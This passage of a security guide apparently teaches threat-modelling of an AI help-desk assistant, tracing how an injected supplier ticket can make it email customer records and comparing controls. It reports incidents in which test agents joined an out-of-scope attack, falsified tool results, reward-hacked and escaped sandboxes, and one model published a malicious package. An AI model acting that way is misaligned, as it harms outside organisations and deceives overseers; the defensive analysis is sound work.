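Published experiments are of limited help here. Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, examined 22 studies that attacked working agents and released code or other materials. Most of the evidence concerned single agents, attacked through their prompts, memory or tools. Baek and colleagues caution that this describes the studies they selected, not all research.

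METR's findings on the Hugging Face incident are some of the best available evidence that requests spread among agents. One agent became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments on the message board while it was active. Other agents passed on parts of its work. METR found that nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received assignments that led back to the coordinator. Agents that joined the attack often acknowledged in their written reasoning that it was out of scope, and cited helping their peers as a reason to take part.

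OpenAI had meant these agents to work separately and put them in separate sandboxes, but they shared the package service and used it to leave messages for one another. A company that runs several copies of one assistant should trace the stores and services the copies share, even if the diagram shows no arrow between them.

### Asking humans for approval

The obvious control for the supplier's ticket, having a person approve every outgoing email, works only if that person keeps reading the emails. Suppose the assistant answers 400 questions a day and a quarter of them lead to an email. One employee then has 100 emails to approve, which takes 50 minutes a day at 30 seconds each. After a month of harmless requests, the employee starts approving them without reading, and one of the emails contains a customer record.

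An attacker can add to reviewers' workload. In OWASP's threat model of an expense-claims agent, hidden instructions trigger thousands of low-priority approval requests, and the tired reviewers approve a large fraudulent one. OWASP recommends automating low-risk approvals and limiting the number of requests. If the help-desk program sent emails to employees automatically and held only those with outside addresses, the approver might have five to read instead of 100.

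OWASP also suggests giving reviewers short AI-written explanations of each request. That is risky for this assistant, because the model that read the ticket could write a reassuring explanation of a harmful email. The screen should show the actual recipient, text and attachments, which the program can take directly from the tool call.

The Hugging Face incident shows why it matters where a reviewer's information comes from. METR found that at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained falsified results from tool calls, mostly small tests. OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. These statements are hard to reconcile, though they may refer to different runs or logs. For the help-desk team, the safe choice is to keep the log and the approval screen where the model cannot write to them.

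Baek and colleagues found comparatively little testing of threats that involve people working with agents, so there is no good figure for how quickly approvers stop paying attention. But in two recent cases, trained people passed over real warnings. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked an alert to one of the cyber tests, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that human reviewers sometimes dismissed automated warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms. The warnings had begun to arrive faster than the company could deal with them. Neither case involved approving an agent's individual actions, but both show why adding a person to the design does not guarantee a working control.

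### Harm without an attacker

A customer cannot sign in, and a support employee asks the assistant to get the problem fixed today. The sign-in software vendor replies that it cannot reproduce the fault. The assistant emails the vendor the customer's full record so that its engineers can test with real data. A customer record has left the company, as in the supplier's ticket, but here nobody hid an instruction and the employee's request was reasonable.

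Controls that scan for malicious text would find nothing here. The reviewers need to ask what the assistant does when it cannot finish a task within its limits. It should stop and tell the employee what is missing. A suitable response measure is that no part of the record leaves the company, even if the task fails as a result.

Impossible tasks played a large part in the Hugging Face incident. The tasks that no model had ever solved made up 22 per cent of OpenAI's test (198 of 898) but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to take part the longer they worked. Training had sometimes rewarded similar behaviour. One agent had to set a particular time on a post on a practice website, but the site offered no way to do so. The agent took control of the machine and changed the time, and the training process counted this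 as success.

The agents were also trying to get around a check that did not exist. According to METR, they found a way to produce passing answers early on, but expected the scoring program to reject answers they had not reached legitimately. In METR's account, much of what they did next, including the attack on Hugging Face, was an attempt to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI puts more emphasis on their search for solutions. Whatever their motive, the agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was out of scope.

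After OpenAI disclosed the incident, Anthropic reviewed its own records of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The models were supposed to attack fictional targets on a closed network run by an outside partner. They were told they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner had left the connection open.

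The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company's systems, and continued. The fictional target had the same name as a real website.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious software package on a public registry, where 15 real systems downloaded and ran it in about an hour. It had considered that this would be wrong on the real internet, then concluded that it was in a simulation.
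- **An internal research model** compromised one company's application, worked out that the target was real, and stopped.

Anthropic warns against inferring a trend from three uncontrolled cases. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported a separate case in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during a test. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, so an open connection that nobody knew about cannot explain its actions.

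Anthropic wrongly assumed that the environment in its tests matched its description. The company had relied largely on the environment's configuration and had few other safeguards if the configuration was wrong. It now advises its partners to check that every task is solvable and to state limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of as facts ("You do not have internet access"), because if the stated fact is false, the model has no rule to follow.

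The same mistake is easy to make in the help-desk assistant's prompt. "You can only email employees" is false, because the tool accepts any address. "Do not email anyone outside the company" would still apply after the model encountered evidence of this. Even with that wording, the program should enforce the limit itself.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, left test environments or faked results. Calculating a failure rate would also require knowing how many tasks agents completed in the same period.

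### Runaway cost

An agent that keeps retrying can also run up a large bill. Suppose the record tool breaks while the assistant is working through tickets overnight. The draft has no limit on the number of rounds, so the assistant retries every 30 seconds for eight hours, or 960 times.

The cost grows faster than the number of attempts because the model rereads its earlier input in every round, and providers charge by the token (a word or part of a word). If each round adds 1,000 tokens, the model reads 1,000 × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens in total over *n* rounds. The prices below assume a hypothetical rate of $2 per million tokens.

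| Rounds | Tokens read | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55,000 | $0.11 |
| 100 | 5.05 million | $10.10 |
| 960 | 461 million | $923 |

Discounts for repeated input would reduce these figures, but 20 stuck tickets would multiply them. Reviewers should ask what stops a task that is making no progress and who finds out. A limit of 20 rounds per task would stop this one after ten minutes, and a daily spending limit would catch failures the team had not foreseen.

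An agent's excess traffic may disrupt other systems before the bill arrives. On 4 July, OpenAI's agents sent so much traffic to the package service that it stopped working. OWASP lists exhausting computing power and paid quotas as an attack, but a review should also trace how this could happen by accident, since broken tools are far more common than attackers who want to waste the company's money.

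### Security review or safety analysis

OpenAI's report has separate chapters on lessons for security and alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intended). A company reviewing its own agent has to decide whether one group should examine both.

The main argument for a single review is that the same design decisions affect both kinds of scenario. A rule that blocks email to outside addresses stops the supplier's ticket and also stops an assistant that shares too much to be helpful. Designers control much of the model's surroundings, which may matter a great deal. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the setup and instructions from its public coding product could cut attempts to compromise outside infrastructure by more than 99%. OpenAI has an interest in that result, and nobody else appears to have checked it.

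If the work is divided, both groups may also leave out the sign-in scenario, the security group because it has no attacker and the safety group because it is about email permissions.

The argument for a separate analysis is that a design review can show that a record could leave the system through the email tool, but not why a model would send it. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that rewarded cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems, while the original model and several public ones did not misbehave to the same degree. A data flow diagram would not show this difference. Finding it takes access to the model, repeated experiments and people who can interpret the results.

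A security group may also close its finding too early. In early July, OpenAI fixed the faults it knew about, but the agents still had impossible tasks and kept looking for ways around them. Ordinary security reviews also start from valuable assets. Anthropic points out that a test range full of fictional companies seemed low-risk because nothing in it was real, but the danger came from what the agent could reach outside the range.

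First impressions of an incident's cause can be wrong. In July, Anthropic judged its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By the end of August, it had added two alignment problems to the operational one: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. If Anthropic had sent the July cases only to its security staff, those problems might have received less attention.

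Scenarios without an attacker should therefore stay in the design review, since most of the controls are there. A company also needs a separate safety analysis if it trains or modifies its own model, or runs a model with reduced safeguards. The help-desk company rents its model, so it cannot train it or run the deeper experiments. It can ask the provider for test results on overreaching and design the email tool on the assumption that the model will sometimes overreach.

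## Tracing a scenario through the design

The reviewers trace a scenario by following its event from the source to the harm, or to whatever stops it. They trace one scenario at a time, starting at the top of the ranked list.

### The procedure

1. **State the scenario.** The facilitator reads out all six parts, and the group agrees which harm would end the trace.
2. **Follow the event to the next trust boundary.** The designer names the part that receives it and describes what arrives there.
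3. **Ask what the design does there.** "We validate all input" is too general. The designer has to say what the validation would do with an ordinary printer complaint that has one extra sentence in it.
4. **Record the control and the evidence for it.** If there is no control, the scribe writes "none".
5. **Assume that the control fails.** The group does this even if everyone trusts the control.
6. **Continue to the harm.** The group repeats steps 2 to 5 at each boundary until the harm occurs or the event has nowhere left to go.
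7. **Write the finding.** The scribe reads it back before the group starts another trace.

Before anyone has built the assistant, the best evidence for a control is a written decision detailed enough for a programmer to follow. Once the assistant exists, a configuration file or a test result is better. An instruction in the prompt is not evidence that the model will follow it. If somebody only remembers agreeing to a control, the scribe should write "assumed" and name the person who will check.

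Step 5 applies even when a control is sound, though a designer may object. If the trace ended at the first good control, nobody would examine what lies behind it. In EchoLeak, Microsoft had controls at several boundaries, and the attack got past all of them. Schneider wants at least two independent controls for every high-priority step in an attack. Two controls are independent only if the same trick can't defeat both. For example, if one language model checks both tickets for instructions and outgoing emails, the same wording might get past both checks.

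Schneider also advises teams to understand the whole path before proposing controls. If someone suggests a ticket filter at the second boundary, the group could spend the session designing the filter and never find out that the email tool accepts any address.

### Following the supplier's ticket

The table follows the supplier's ticket through the draft design on a day when a customer-support employee asks about the printer.

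| Crossing | What happens in the draft | Control and evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier to ticket form | The supplier signs in and files the ticket | Supplier login, confirmed by the ticket system's settings |
| Ticket system to index | The indexing software copies the ticket and stores its passages | None |
| Index to prompt | The search returns the ticket, and the program puts it beside internal pages without marking its source | None |
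| Prompt to model and back | The model reads the instruction and requests a record lookup | None; the reviewers assume that the model obeys |
| Program to customer database | The record tool opens the customer's record under the assistant's own account | One record per call, as written in the draft |
| Database to prompt | The program adds the record to the model's input, where the supplier's text still is | None |
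| Program to supplier, by email | The email tool sends the record to the address in the ticket | None; nobody has decided whether outside addresses are allowed |

The supplier login works as intended, but it only establishes who filed the ticket. If it failed, strangers could file tickets too, and the rest of the path would stay the same.

The limit of one record per call is weaker than it looked when the team recorded it as a non-risk. One bad call still can't expose the whole customer table. But the draft doesn't limit the number of rounds, so a ticket could include instructions to look up a hundred customers one after another. The team should keep the non-risk and add a finding about the missing limit on rounds.

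The database accepts the lookup because the assistant's account is valid. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take. In this trace, nobody with authority over customer records has asked for the lookup, and the database has no way to detect that.

The scenario also requires the operator to trace the attempt to the ticket within an hour. The log shows when the assistant looked up a record and sent an email, but not whose question led to these actions or which passages were in the prompt. The operator would have to guess the question and search again, hoping that the index hadn't changed. The draft therefore fails both parts of the response measure.

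### Component review and path review

Schneider argues that reviewers who examine each component separately can approve a design like this one. He describes a STRIDE review of a company assistant in which every part seems acceptable. The mailbox requires sign-in, software filters the retrieved documents, only authorised people can change the model's instructions, and the tools check permissions. An attack like EchoLeak would still succeed, because it uses each part as intended.

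The help-desk draft is too weak for a fair test of this claim, because anyone reviewing the email tool alone would notice that it accepts any address. Suppose the team first fixes the obvious faults, so that the record tool uses the employee's permissions and the email tool can send only to employees and registered suppliers. A component review might then go as follows.

| Component | Reviewer's question | Answer |
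|---|---|---|
| Ticket form | Can an outsider file a ticket under a supplier's name? | No, suppliers sign in |
| Index | Can anyone alter a stored ticket? | No, only the indexing software can write to the index |
| Record tool | Can it open a record that the employee could not? | No, it checks her permissions |
| Email tool | Can it write to a stranger? | No, only to employees and registered suppliers |
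| Log | Can someone deny having made a request? | No, it names the employee |

All five answers are satisfactory, but the supplier still gets the record. The supplier is registered, the employee is allowed to open customer records, and both tools receive requests that pass their checks. The fault is that a supplier's text can cause the system to email a customer record, and no question in the table covers that.

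STRIDE's supporters can reply that its six categories are not limited to single components. Reviewers can apply them to an interaction, meaning a flow and the parts at both ends. For the model's request to the record tool, they would ask whose authority the request relies on. The text that prompted it came from a supplier, who is not allowed to read customer records, so the request is an elevation of privilege. Reviewers can also apply the categories to the whole path, from the ticket form to the supplier's inbox, and find information disclosure.

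Schneider accepts this point. He writes that an EchoLeak-style attack looks compliant when reviewers apply STRIDE to each component, but not when they apply it to the attack path. *Worked Example* also shows that dividing a system into parts doesn't have to hide the paths between them. It lists threats layer by layer and then adds three that cross layers. In one, an attacker uses prompt injection to make a support agent take another customer's data from the customer database. Each action in the chain appears legitimate, according to the entry.

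Schneider's evidence for his claim is an illustration, and he wrote its component review himself, knowing which attack it had to miss. A stricter reviewer might not have accepted that filtering made the retrieved documents safe. Microsoft partly supports him, reporting that many teams find AI systems more likely to fail in the gaps between components than at their most obvious boundaries, but it gives no figures. The safest conclusion is that reviewers who only examine each component separately can miss this kind of fault, whatever list of threats they use.

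Reviewers who trace scenarios see only the parts of the design that those scenarios reach. If no scenario involves backups, the traces will miss them, but a reviewer going through the components one by one would ask who can copy each store. A team should therefore trace its most important scenarios and then quickly review the components that the traces missed.

### Drawing the attack tree

The trace covers one route, but the supplier may have others. An attack tree shows the routes together, with the attacker's goal at the top and the steps towards it branching off below. The attacker must complete every step under an AND node but only one step under an OR node.

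Schneider warns that a vague goal such as "attacker compromises the agent" leads to branches that are just as vague. The "evil user story" from the scenario meeting gives this tree a specific goal:

```
GOAL: The supplier obtains a customer's record
  AND
  |-- A. The supplier's instruction reaches the prompt
  |     OR
  |     |-- A1. The search returns his ticket
  |     |-- A2. The program loads a memory note copied from his ticket
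  |
  |-- B. The model follows the instruction
  |
  |-- C. The record tool returns the record
  |
  |-- D. The record reaches the supplier
        OR
        |-- D1. The assistant emails it to him
        |-- D2. The chat window sends it out in an image address
```

The tree has four routes, because the supplier can combine either way in with either way out. The trace followed A1 and D1. Every route passes through B and C, so a control at either step would affect all four. For example, the program could block step C by withdrawing the record tool whenever a supplier's text is in the prompt. It would have to identify the memory notes that contain a supplier's text, and the draft doesn't record which ones do.

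A tree takes time to draw, and Schneider reserves it for the highest-risk scenarios. A team gains little from a tree if the scenario has a single route and an obvious fix.

### Putting numbers on the tree

Reviewers can compare controls by estimating how likely each step is. The numbers below are invented. An attempt is one printer question that an employee asks while a malicious ticket is in the index.

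- The search returns the ticket in 0.2 of attempts.
- Once the ticket is in the prompt, the model follows the instruction in 0.05 of cases.
- Once the model has followed the instruction, the email leaves in every case (1.0), because nothing in the draft blocks the lookup or the email.

The supplier needs all of these steps, so the reviewers multiply their probabilities to get 0.2 × 0.05 × 1.0 = 0.01, or 1 per cent per attempt. If *p* is the chance of success in one attempt, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 15 printer questions a day, the supplier has 300 attempts in 20 working days.

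| Design | Chance per attempt | Expected successes in 300 attempts | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 0.2 × 0.05 × 1.0 = 1% | 3 | 95% |
| With a filter that halves the middle step | 0.2 × 0.025 × 1.0 = 0.5% | 1.5 | 78% |
| With email restricted to company addresses | 0.2 × 0.05 × 0 = 0 | 0 by this route | 0 by this route |

The filter is worth having because it halves the expected number of stolen records, but it probably won't prevent the first theft. To bring the chance of any theft below 5 per cent, it would have to stop more than 98 per cent of the instructions that now succeed. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, criticises vendors who advertise filters that catch 95 per cent of attacks, which he considers a failing grade in web security. In this example, a 95 per cent filter would leave a 14 per cent chance of at least one theft.

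Restricting email works differently because ordinary program code compares the recipient with a list. The supplier can't change the result of that comparison by rewording his ticket. However, the assistant can no longer email ticket updates to suppliers, so an employee has to send them.

The model's rate of obedience is the least certain of the three estimates. If it were 0.005 instead of 0.05, the chance of at least one theft under the draft would be 26 per cent, and if it were 0.5, theft would be almost certain. The order of the three designs stays the same in each case, so reviewers can use the arithmetic to choose between controls, but they shouldn't present 95 per cent as a forecast.

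The formula also assumes that attempts are independent. Suppose instead that the model always obeys one wording in 20 and always ignores the other 19. The average rate is still 0.05, but a supplier who files one ticket has at most a 5 per cent chance, however many employees ask about the printer. If he files 60 tickets with different wordings, and the search returns each at least once, his chance is about 95 per cent.

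A determined supplier will do better still, because he can tell that a ticket has failed when no email arrives and use each failure to improve the next ticket. A filter's success rate against a fixed set of known attacks is therefore a poor guide to how it will perform against him. Willison (2025) reports in *New prompt injection papers* that researchers who kept adapting their attacks got past 12 published defences, with success rates above 90 per cent against most of them.

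### What-if questions

The zero in the table is only as good as the address check. Schneider challenges each proposed control by asking what happens if someone bypasses it, if someone misconfigures it, and if the attacker knows about it and adapts. The help-desk team might get these answers:

| What if… | Answer for the address check |
|---|---|
| someone bypasses it? | The supplier uses an image address instead (D2), and the email tool never runs |
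| someone misconfigures it? | The program looks for the company's name anywhere in an address and accepts an outside address that contains it |
| the attacker knows about it and adapts? | The supplier has the record sent to the ticket system's own address, and the message appears on his ticket |

The last answer is easy to miss because the ticket system has a company address. *Worked Example* describes a similar route, where the agent puts stolen data into a support ticket that the attacker can read. The team could close this route by allowing only individual employees' mailboxes, which the program would look up in the staff directory. The team would then have to check whether any of those mailboxes automatically forwards messages outside the company.

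The team can use the same questions to improve weaker controls. If it also adds a ticket filter, a supplier might disguise his instruction with lookalike letters or an encoding that the model can read. Schneider recommends converting the text to a standard form and decoding it, then scanning for both known phrases and requests to take action.

Some of his answers also need to be tested with what-if questions. He suggests countering approvers who stop reading by automatically increasing scrutiny when they approve more than 95 per cent of requests. But if 99 per cent of the help desk's emails are harmless, a careful approver will exceed that threshold every day, and the extra scrutiny will become routine too.

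A group can invent what-ifs indefinitely, but it can reasonably stop when the next failure would no longer depend on the assistant, as when an employee properly receives a record and then sells it. The company needs controls for that too, but it would need them even without the assistant.

### Attack-defence trees

An attack-defence tree adds the defender's controls to an attack tree. A step in the attack can have a control attached to it, and that control can have a counterattack. After the what-if questions, the email branch looks like this:

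```
D1. The assistant emails the record to the supplier
    DEFENCE: The email tool accepts only company addresses
        COUNTERATTACK: Email it to the ticket system, where the supplier can read it
            DEFENCE: The email tool accepts only employees' personal mailboxes
```

Schneider recommends the notation partly because, he says, research found that practitioners understand and accept it. The research is encouraging, but it didn't study practitioners. Broccia, ter Beek and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Understandability and Acceptance of Attack-Defense Trees for Modelling Security Requirements*, tested 25 students, professors and researchers from universities and a research institute. Four-fifths had never been taught the notation. After watching a training video, the participants answered questions about abstract trees, changed some realistic trees, and then answered questions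 about fuller versions of them.

In *Evaluating the understandability and user acceptance of Attack-Defense Trees*, Broccia, ter Beek and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in a classroom, with a live training session and on paper instead of in an online editor. Nearly all of the 49 participants were computer engineering students, and the analysis left out two of them. The table gives the average share of correct answers.

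| Task | First experiment | Repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Answer questions about realistic trees | 91% | 92% |
| Recognise the parts and rules of the notation | 78% | 81% |
| Extend or change a tree | 61% | 75% |
| Average of the three tasks | 77% | 83% |

Participants in both experiments found reading a tree easier than changing one. In the first, their score for changing trees was not significantly above the researchers' pass mark of 60 per cent. Some had trouble with the online editor, which may partly explain why scores improved when participants worked on paper.

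A design review also includes people from outside engineering. In *A limited technical background is sufficient for attack-defense tree acceptability*, Schiele and Gadyatskaya (2025) tested 102 people, 49 of whom had a limited background in computer science. They concluded that people need very little technical background to accept attack-defense tree notation.

These studies tested whether people can use and accept the trees, not whether drawing them helps a team find more faults. For the help-desk review, it seems sensible for the security reviewer to draw the tree and for everyone else to read it and correct any factual errors. The data owner may struggle to add a branch but can easily point out that suppliers can read those messages.

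### Checking a whole session

Traces and trees cover only the routes that reviewers think of. Reviewers can also check what the assistant is able to do within one session, which doesn't require them to predict an attack's route or wording. If a session combines private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out (Willison's "lethal trifecta"), an attacker can put an instruction in the content that tells the assistant to send them the data.

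Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers demonstrated thefts of this kind, including ChatGPT, Slack and GitHub Copilot Chat. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of these vulnerabilities, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave the system. The help-desk team does the same when it restricts email.

The trifecta covers only the theft of data. A ticket that makes an assistant reset an employee's password can do serious harm without any data leaving the company. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the check to such actions. Under this rule, an agent may have no more than two of these properties in a session:

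- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

"Changing state" means altering something, such as a password or a booking. An agent that needs all three properties must not act without supervision by a person or another reliable check. Meta offers the rule as a stopgap until someone finds a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection.

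In Meta's example, which resembles the supplier's ticket, an email assistant reads a spam message and forwards the user's private mail to the sender. Removing any one of the three properties would prevent the attack. The help-desk team has the same three options, but two of them are harder to carry out than they seem.

| Property to remove | Change to the assistant | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy inputs | Keep supplier tickets out of any session that can open customer records | Customers can edit their own records, and memory notes may contain a supplier's text |
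| Private data | Withdraw the record tool once a supplier's ticket is in the prompt | Many internal pages are private too |
| Changing state or communicating externally | Send email only to employees' personal mailboxes, block outside images and stop saving memory notes | Ticket updates to suppliers need a person, and the assistant stops learning about its users |

The last option is the most practical. Meta describes a version in which the email assistant may write only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. Meta also allows an agent to switch properties during a session if the switch breaks the path from the attacker's text to the harm. For example, the help-desk program could disable email and outside images as soon as the assistant opens a customer record. The switch has to be one-way because the record and the supplier's text both stay in the prompt.

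Meta treats a session as new when the agent starts with an empty context, but the help-desk program loads memory notes into every session. A supplier's instruction that the assistant saved on Monday is therefore an untrustworthy input on Wednesday, even if no ticket is in the prompt. Meta doesn't specify whether an agent's own memory counts as state, but for this assistant it should, because a saved note can affect every later session.

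An agent that follows the rule can still cause harm. In a passage he later added to *New prompt injection papers*, Willison objects that an agent that processes untrustworthy input and can change state can do harm even without access to private data. For example, a help-desk assistant with no access to records could follow instructions in a malicious ticket and email every employee a link to a fake sign-in page. Meta also cautions that the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges, and that a user may confirm a warning without reading it.

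Because of these limits, the session check is a poor substitute for tracing, but it is a good test of whether the tracing was thorough. If a session has all three properties and the group has found no path to harm, the group has probably missed a path.

### The finding record

*Worked Example* describes each threat by its source, the conditions it needs, the attacker's action and the impact. A finding also has to record how this particular design responds and how the reviewers know. The scribe's completed record for the supplier's ticket might look like this:

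| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | F-01: A supplier's ticket can make the assistant email a customer record outside the company |
| Design reviewed | First draft, before any code exists |
| Conditions | The supplier can file tickets; an employee asks a question that brings up his ticket |
| Path | Ticket form, index, prompt, model, record tool, prompt, email tool, supplier |
| Required response | No part of the record leaves by email, even if the model obeys the ticket every time |
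| Actual response | The program runs both tool calls, and the record leaves |
| Existing controls | Supplier login (ticket system's settings); one record per call (written in the draft). Neither blocks the path |
| "Never do" boundaries broken | Sending a customer record outside the company; using a tool because a ticket said to |
| Classification | Risk |
| Impact | 4 out of 5 |
| Likelihood | About 1% per attempt, from invented estimates; likely to rise if the supplier adapts |
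| Proposed controls | The email tool accepts only employees' personal mailboxes; the program withdraws the record tool while a supplier's text is in the prompt |
| What-if results | Automatic forwarding could defeat the mailbox check; memory notes need source labels before the program can withdraw the record tool reliably |
| Session check | Every session has all three properties |
| Open question | May the assistant email suppliers at all? The head of the help desk decides before coding starts |
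| Related findings | F-02: image addresses can carry data out. F-03: the log cannot link an email to a ticket. F-04: nothing limits the number of lookups |
| Status | Open; the team still has to write and test a requirement |

The related findings came from the same trace, but each needs its own record because different people will fix them. For example, the developers of the chat window can block outside images, while the operator decides what the log contains. If the scribe recorded all the findings under F-01, someone might close that record once the email tool was fixed and leave the other routes open.

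The record separates what the reviewers confirmed from what they assumed. They confirmed the login in the ticket system's settings but guessed the 1 per cent figure. If a later test shows that the model obeys half of such tickets, the team can correct the likelihood without repeating the trace, because the path and the missing controls would not change.

The scribe should also write down the finding when a trace ends without harm. Suppose the company decides that the assistant may never email suppliers, and the reviewers conclude that a record can't leave by email. That conclusion depends on the mailbox check and on the mail server blocking automatic forwarding. If the scribe writes down both conditions, an administrator who later wants to allow forwarding can see which finding to reopen.

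## Adding findings to a threat library

A threat library is a maintained catalogue of threats that reviewers reuse from one review to the next. Finding F-01 concerns a single draft of one assistant, and the team can close it once the email tool accepts only employees' mailboxes. Next year, another team in the company may build a recruitment assistant that reads applicants' CVs and sends email. Its reviewers will have to find the same fault again unless someone has recorded it in a form they can use.

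A finding describes how one design responds to a scenario, while a library entry describes a threat to any system of a certain kind. F-01 depends on a supplier who can file tickets and an employee who asks about a printer. The entry's preconditions have to be properties that someone unfamiliar with the finding could check in another system, such as whether outsiders can write text that the agent reads. The entry also generalises the entry point, path, impact and controls. F-01's status and 1 per cent likelihood stay in the finding because they apply only to the design reviewed.

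An entry also needs a permanent identifier, so that findings in many systems can refer to the same threat even after someone rewords its title. It needs an owner who decides on changes, and dates showing when someone last checked it. Links to related entries help a reviewer who has found a similar threat get to the right one. The entry's evidence shows whether anyone has carried out the attack or whether it is only theoretical.

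### Four public libraries

A company can start from four lists that others maintain. Two come from OWASP. The third, ATLAS, catalogues attacks on AI systems and comes from MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. Nouyep and colleagues built the fourth, a catalogue for retrieval systems.

| Library | What one entry describes | Evidence behind an entry | Version and revision |
|---|---|---|---|
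| OWASP's agentic threats, T1 to T17 | A family of threats, with mitigations and example scenarios | Expert judgement and earlier research, with no grade for each entry | Version 1.1, December 2025 |
| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications | One of ten broad risks | Expert judgement and peer review | 2026 edition, published in December 2025 |
| MITRE ATLAS | A technique that an attacker uses for one step; separate case studies show whole attacks | A maturity grade for each technique | Monthly releases, including 2026.07 in July 2026 |
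| Nouyep and colleagues' catalogue | An attack, weakness, risk or mitigation, with links between them | At least one publication for each attack's way in | First published in 2026, with no fixed schedule |

OWASP's 17 families are easy to read, but their examples vary widely in quality. Under misaligned and deceptive behaviour, OWASP lists an agent that claimed to have impaired vision so that a person it hired would solve a CAPTCHA, which happened in a test of GPT-4. It also lists a military drone that "reportedly" treated an operator's abort command as an obstacle, but the US Air Force officer who told that story in 2023 later said it was a thought experiment. Reviewers therefore need to check an example's source before reusing it.

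The Top 10 is a shorter list for setting priorities. OWASP (2025) released it on 9 December 2025 and updated the 17 threats to match. More than 100 experts contributed to the list, which OWASP calls a starting point. The supplier's ticket falls under the entries for goal hijacking (ASI01) and tool misuse (ASI02). These labels help when the team explains F-01 to a manager, but they are too broad for a developer to work out what to change.

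ATLAS grew out of a matrix of attacks that Microsoft, MITRE and 11 other organisations compiled in 2020, according to Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025). ATLAS groups techniques by tactic, meaning the attacker's aim, such as getting data out. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) introduced a maturity grade for each technique: "feasible" if it has worked in a research setting, "demonstrated" if it has worked in an exercise on a realistic system, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident.

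The case studies carry a similar label. On PromptRiskDB, a site that republishes ATLAS records, *Poisoned Postmark MCP Server Email Exfiltration* is an "incident" in which someone impersonated an email company and stole messages from users of a fake tool. *Data Exfiltration via an MCP Server used by Cursor*, also on PromptRiskDB, is an "exercise" by security researchers.

ATLAS is also growing quickly. The September 2025 release had 66 techniques and 33 case studies, and by May 2026 MITRE (2026) listed 101 techniques. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a move to monthly releases and an easier way for outsiders to submit techniques and case studies. ATLAS catalogues what adversaries do, so it has no natural place for failures that involve no adversary, such as an assistant emailing a customer's record to a vendor in an attempt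 to be helpful.

Nouyep and colleagues link entries in more detail. Their catalogue links each type of retrieval system to the surfaces it exposes, and each surface to the attacks it enables. Each attack exploits a weakness and creates a risk to confidentiality, integrity or availability, and mitigations reduce the risk or remove the weakness. They link a surface to an attack only if at least one publication documents how the attack enters through that surface. They extracted 38 attacks, 41 risks and 72 mitigations from 43 publications.

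The standard for mitigations is looser, since "logical deduction" counts as evidence that a mitigation works. Only nine of the 43 publications were mainly about defence, and many mitigations come from the closing pages of papers about attacks. Attackers have since bypassed several of these mitigations. One person did all the coding, and no practitioners have tested the catalogue.

A user can filter the catalogue by answering six questions about a system. For the help-desk assistant, the filter would remove five of the 41 risks because they apply only to knowledge graphs or to images and other media. Of the remaining 36, three would be marked as more serious because the model runs at an outside provider. The assistant's ability to act would add an attack surface for agents, but the catalogue lists no attacks on it. The catalogue also treats each attack separately, so it cannot represent a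 sequence like the one in the supplier's ticket, where an injected instruction is followed by data theft.

None of the four can replace the company's own library, because the public entries don't show which of the company's systems are exposed or which controls it already has. The company would probably do best with a short internal library that links to ATLAS for evidence and to OWASP for common names.

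### Adding the supplier's ticket

Suppose the company's library has 30 entries from earlier reviews, numbered TL-01 to TL-30, and the security reviewer owns it. The help-desk team has four findings from the trace of the supplier's ticket.

The reviewer first removes the details that belong only to this assistant. The supplier becomes anyone outside the company who can write text that an agent reads, and the customer record becomes any private data the agent can access. An entry as general as "An attacker misuses an agent" would be useless because it would match every system. The reviewer can test each detail by asking whether changing it would change the controls. The word "ticket" can go because a poisoned CV needs the same controls as a poisoned ticket, but the entry has to say how the data gets out, since an email and an image address need different controls.

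The next step is to search for an existing entry. Titles are a poor guide, because one author may write "prompt injection" where another writes "data theft", so the reviewer compares preconditions and paths. The result decides what to do with each finding:

- **Merge** if an existing entry has the same preconditions, path and controls. The finding becomes further evidence for it.
- **Extend** if the threat is the same but the finding adds an entry point, an impact or a control.
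- **Create** a new entry if the existing controls would not stop the new threat.

| Finding | Closest existing entry | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| F-01: email can carry a record out | TL-09: outside text makes an agent leak data through an image address | Create TL-31, because blocking images would not stop the email |
| F-02: image addresses can carry data out | TL-09 | Merge |
| F-03: the log cannot link an email to a ticket | None | No new entry, because a poor log does not cause the theft; add better logging to TL-31's controls |
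| F-04: nothing limits the number of lookups | TL-17: an agent that keeps retrying runs up a large bill | Extend TL-17 to cover the theft of many records |

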